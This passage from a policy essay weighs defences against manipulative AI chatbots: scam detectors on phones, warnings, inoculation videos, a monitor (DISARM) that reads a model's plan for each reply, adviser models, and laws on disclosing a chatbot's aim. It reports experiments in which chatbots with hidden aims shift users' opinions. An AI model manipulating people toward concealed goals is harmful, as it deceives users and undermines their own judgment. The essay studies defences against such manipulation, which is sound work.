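The adviser model cut manipulation by about 54% among its users. If 80% of people had it, *e* would be 0.43, and further investment would keep favouring the manipulators. An interface as effective as DISARM would raise *e* to 0.62 at the same level of adoption. Further investment would then favour defence, but only after each side had found about four-fifths of the tricks. These figures are rough because the tools stop some kinds of trick better than others, but adoption seems to matter as much as quality.

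Shevlane and Dafoe reach a compatible conclusion by comparing fields. Software flaws are unusually easy to repair for everyone at once, but defence is much weaker where no good repair exists or where many people must each act for themselves. Their example is a weakness in master-key systems for large buildings, which the owners could fix only by replacing the locks.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps only those who invest in defence. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that some technologies, such as missiles, probably favour the attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that work on defensive AI can also speed up attacks, and that its effects on the balance between attack and defence are hard to predict.

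### How the tools could reach everyone

The closest thing to an automatic repair for people is a default setting, such as those for the AI scam detection that Google introduced for Android calls and text messages in 2024 and 2025. A model on the phone looks for patterns typical of fraud, such as a supposed bank employee asking for an urgent transfer, and the phone shows a warning during the conversation. At launch, the feature was on by default for texts from unknown numbers, but users had to turn it on for calls. The phone beeps during calls to let the other person know about the monitoring.

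There is little evidence on whether these tools protect people. In a 2025 survey by Google and the polling company YouGov, Android users were 58% more likely than iPhone users to report a week without scam texts. That comparison covers all of Android's filters, and the two groups differ in other ways. It also doesn't measure how much money the warnings saved. A trial that gave the feature to randomly chosen customers of a bank and compared their losses with those of other customers would be far more useful.

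Defaults can produce the required levels of adoption. After British law began to require employers to enrol their staff in a pension automatically, participation among eligible private-sector employees rose from 42% in 2012 to 86% in 2019. Employees could opt out, but most didn't. Employers also had to contribute, which gave employees a reason to stay enrolled that a tool that warns people about manipulation would not.

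Governments could also pay for protection, and instruction is the easiest kind to spread. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes an experiment that placed 90-second videos about manipulation techniques, such as scapegoating and false choices, in YouTube's advertising slots, where about 5.4 million users saw them. But people can recognise a trick and still fall for it. In the AI Watchdog experiment, people who read about manipulation beforehand followed about 60% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% for people without any help, a difference that was not statistically significant.

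Public funding would be easier to defend for anti-fraud tools, or for independent tests of how often each defensive tool raises a false alarm, than for an adviser model that comments on politics. A government that funded such a model would be paying for advice to voters about whom to distrust.

How far any of this depends on law varies with what the tool needs to see.

| Tool | What it needs to see | Who controls access to that | Result in its experiment |
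|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Nothing | Nobody | 48% less opinion change |
| Notice of aim and instructions | The chatbot's prompt | Its operator | Shift of 6.3 pp instead of 12.6 |
| DISARM | The model's plan for each reply | Its operator | Shift of 3.3 pp instead of 15.3 |
| AI Watchdog, dismissable alerts | The conversation | The user and the app's maker | 53.7% compliance instead of 71.7% |
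| Adviser model | The conversation | The user and the app's maker | 30.4% success for hidden aims instead of 65.4% |

Operators have good reason not to reveal a chatbot's aim voluntarily. In an experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, people who saw the chatbot's instructions changed their minds less, found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. An honest housing group that published its prompt would therefore be at a disadvantage against a rival that kept its own secret. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosure to be binding and open to audit, since an operator could also publish a false aim. A legal duty would bind honest and reluctant operators alike, but it would have no effect on a gang or a foreign intelligence service running its own model.

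People would have to rely on general warnings and on tools that read the conversation to protect themselves from those persuaders. The tools don't need the persuader's cooperation, but the makers of phones and apps have to give them access. A legislature could require these companies to admit a tool of the user's choice, and to offer one when someone sets up a new phone. It might also have to change the rules on recording, because some American states, including California, require everyone's consent to record a private call.

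A duty to admit guardians would create a new risk. Scammers already pose as bank security staff, and some would certainly offer a free scam detector that read all of its users' messages. The law would therefore have to say which guardians qualify and who checks them, which means that guardians would need a licence to protect people.
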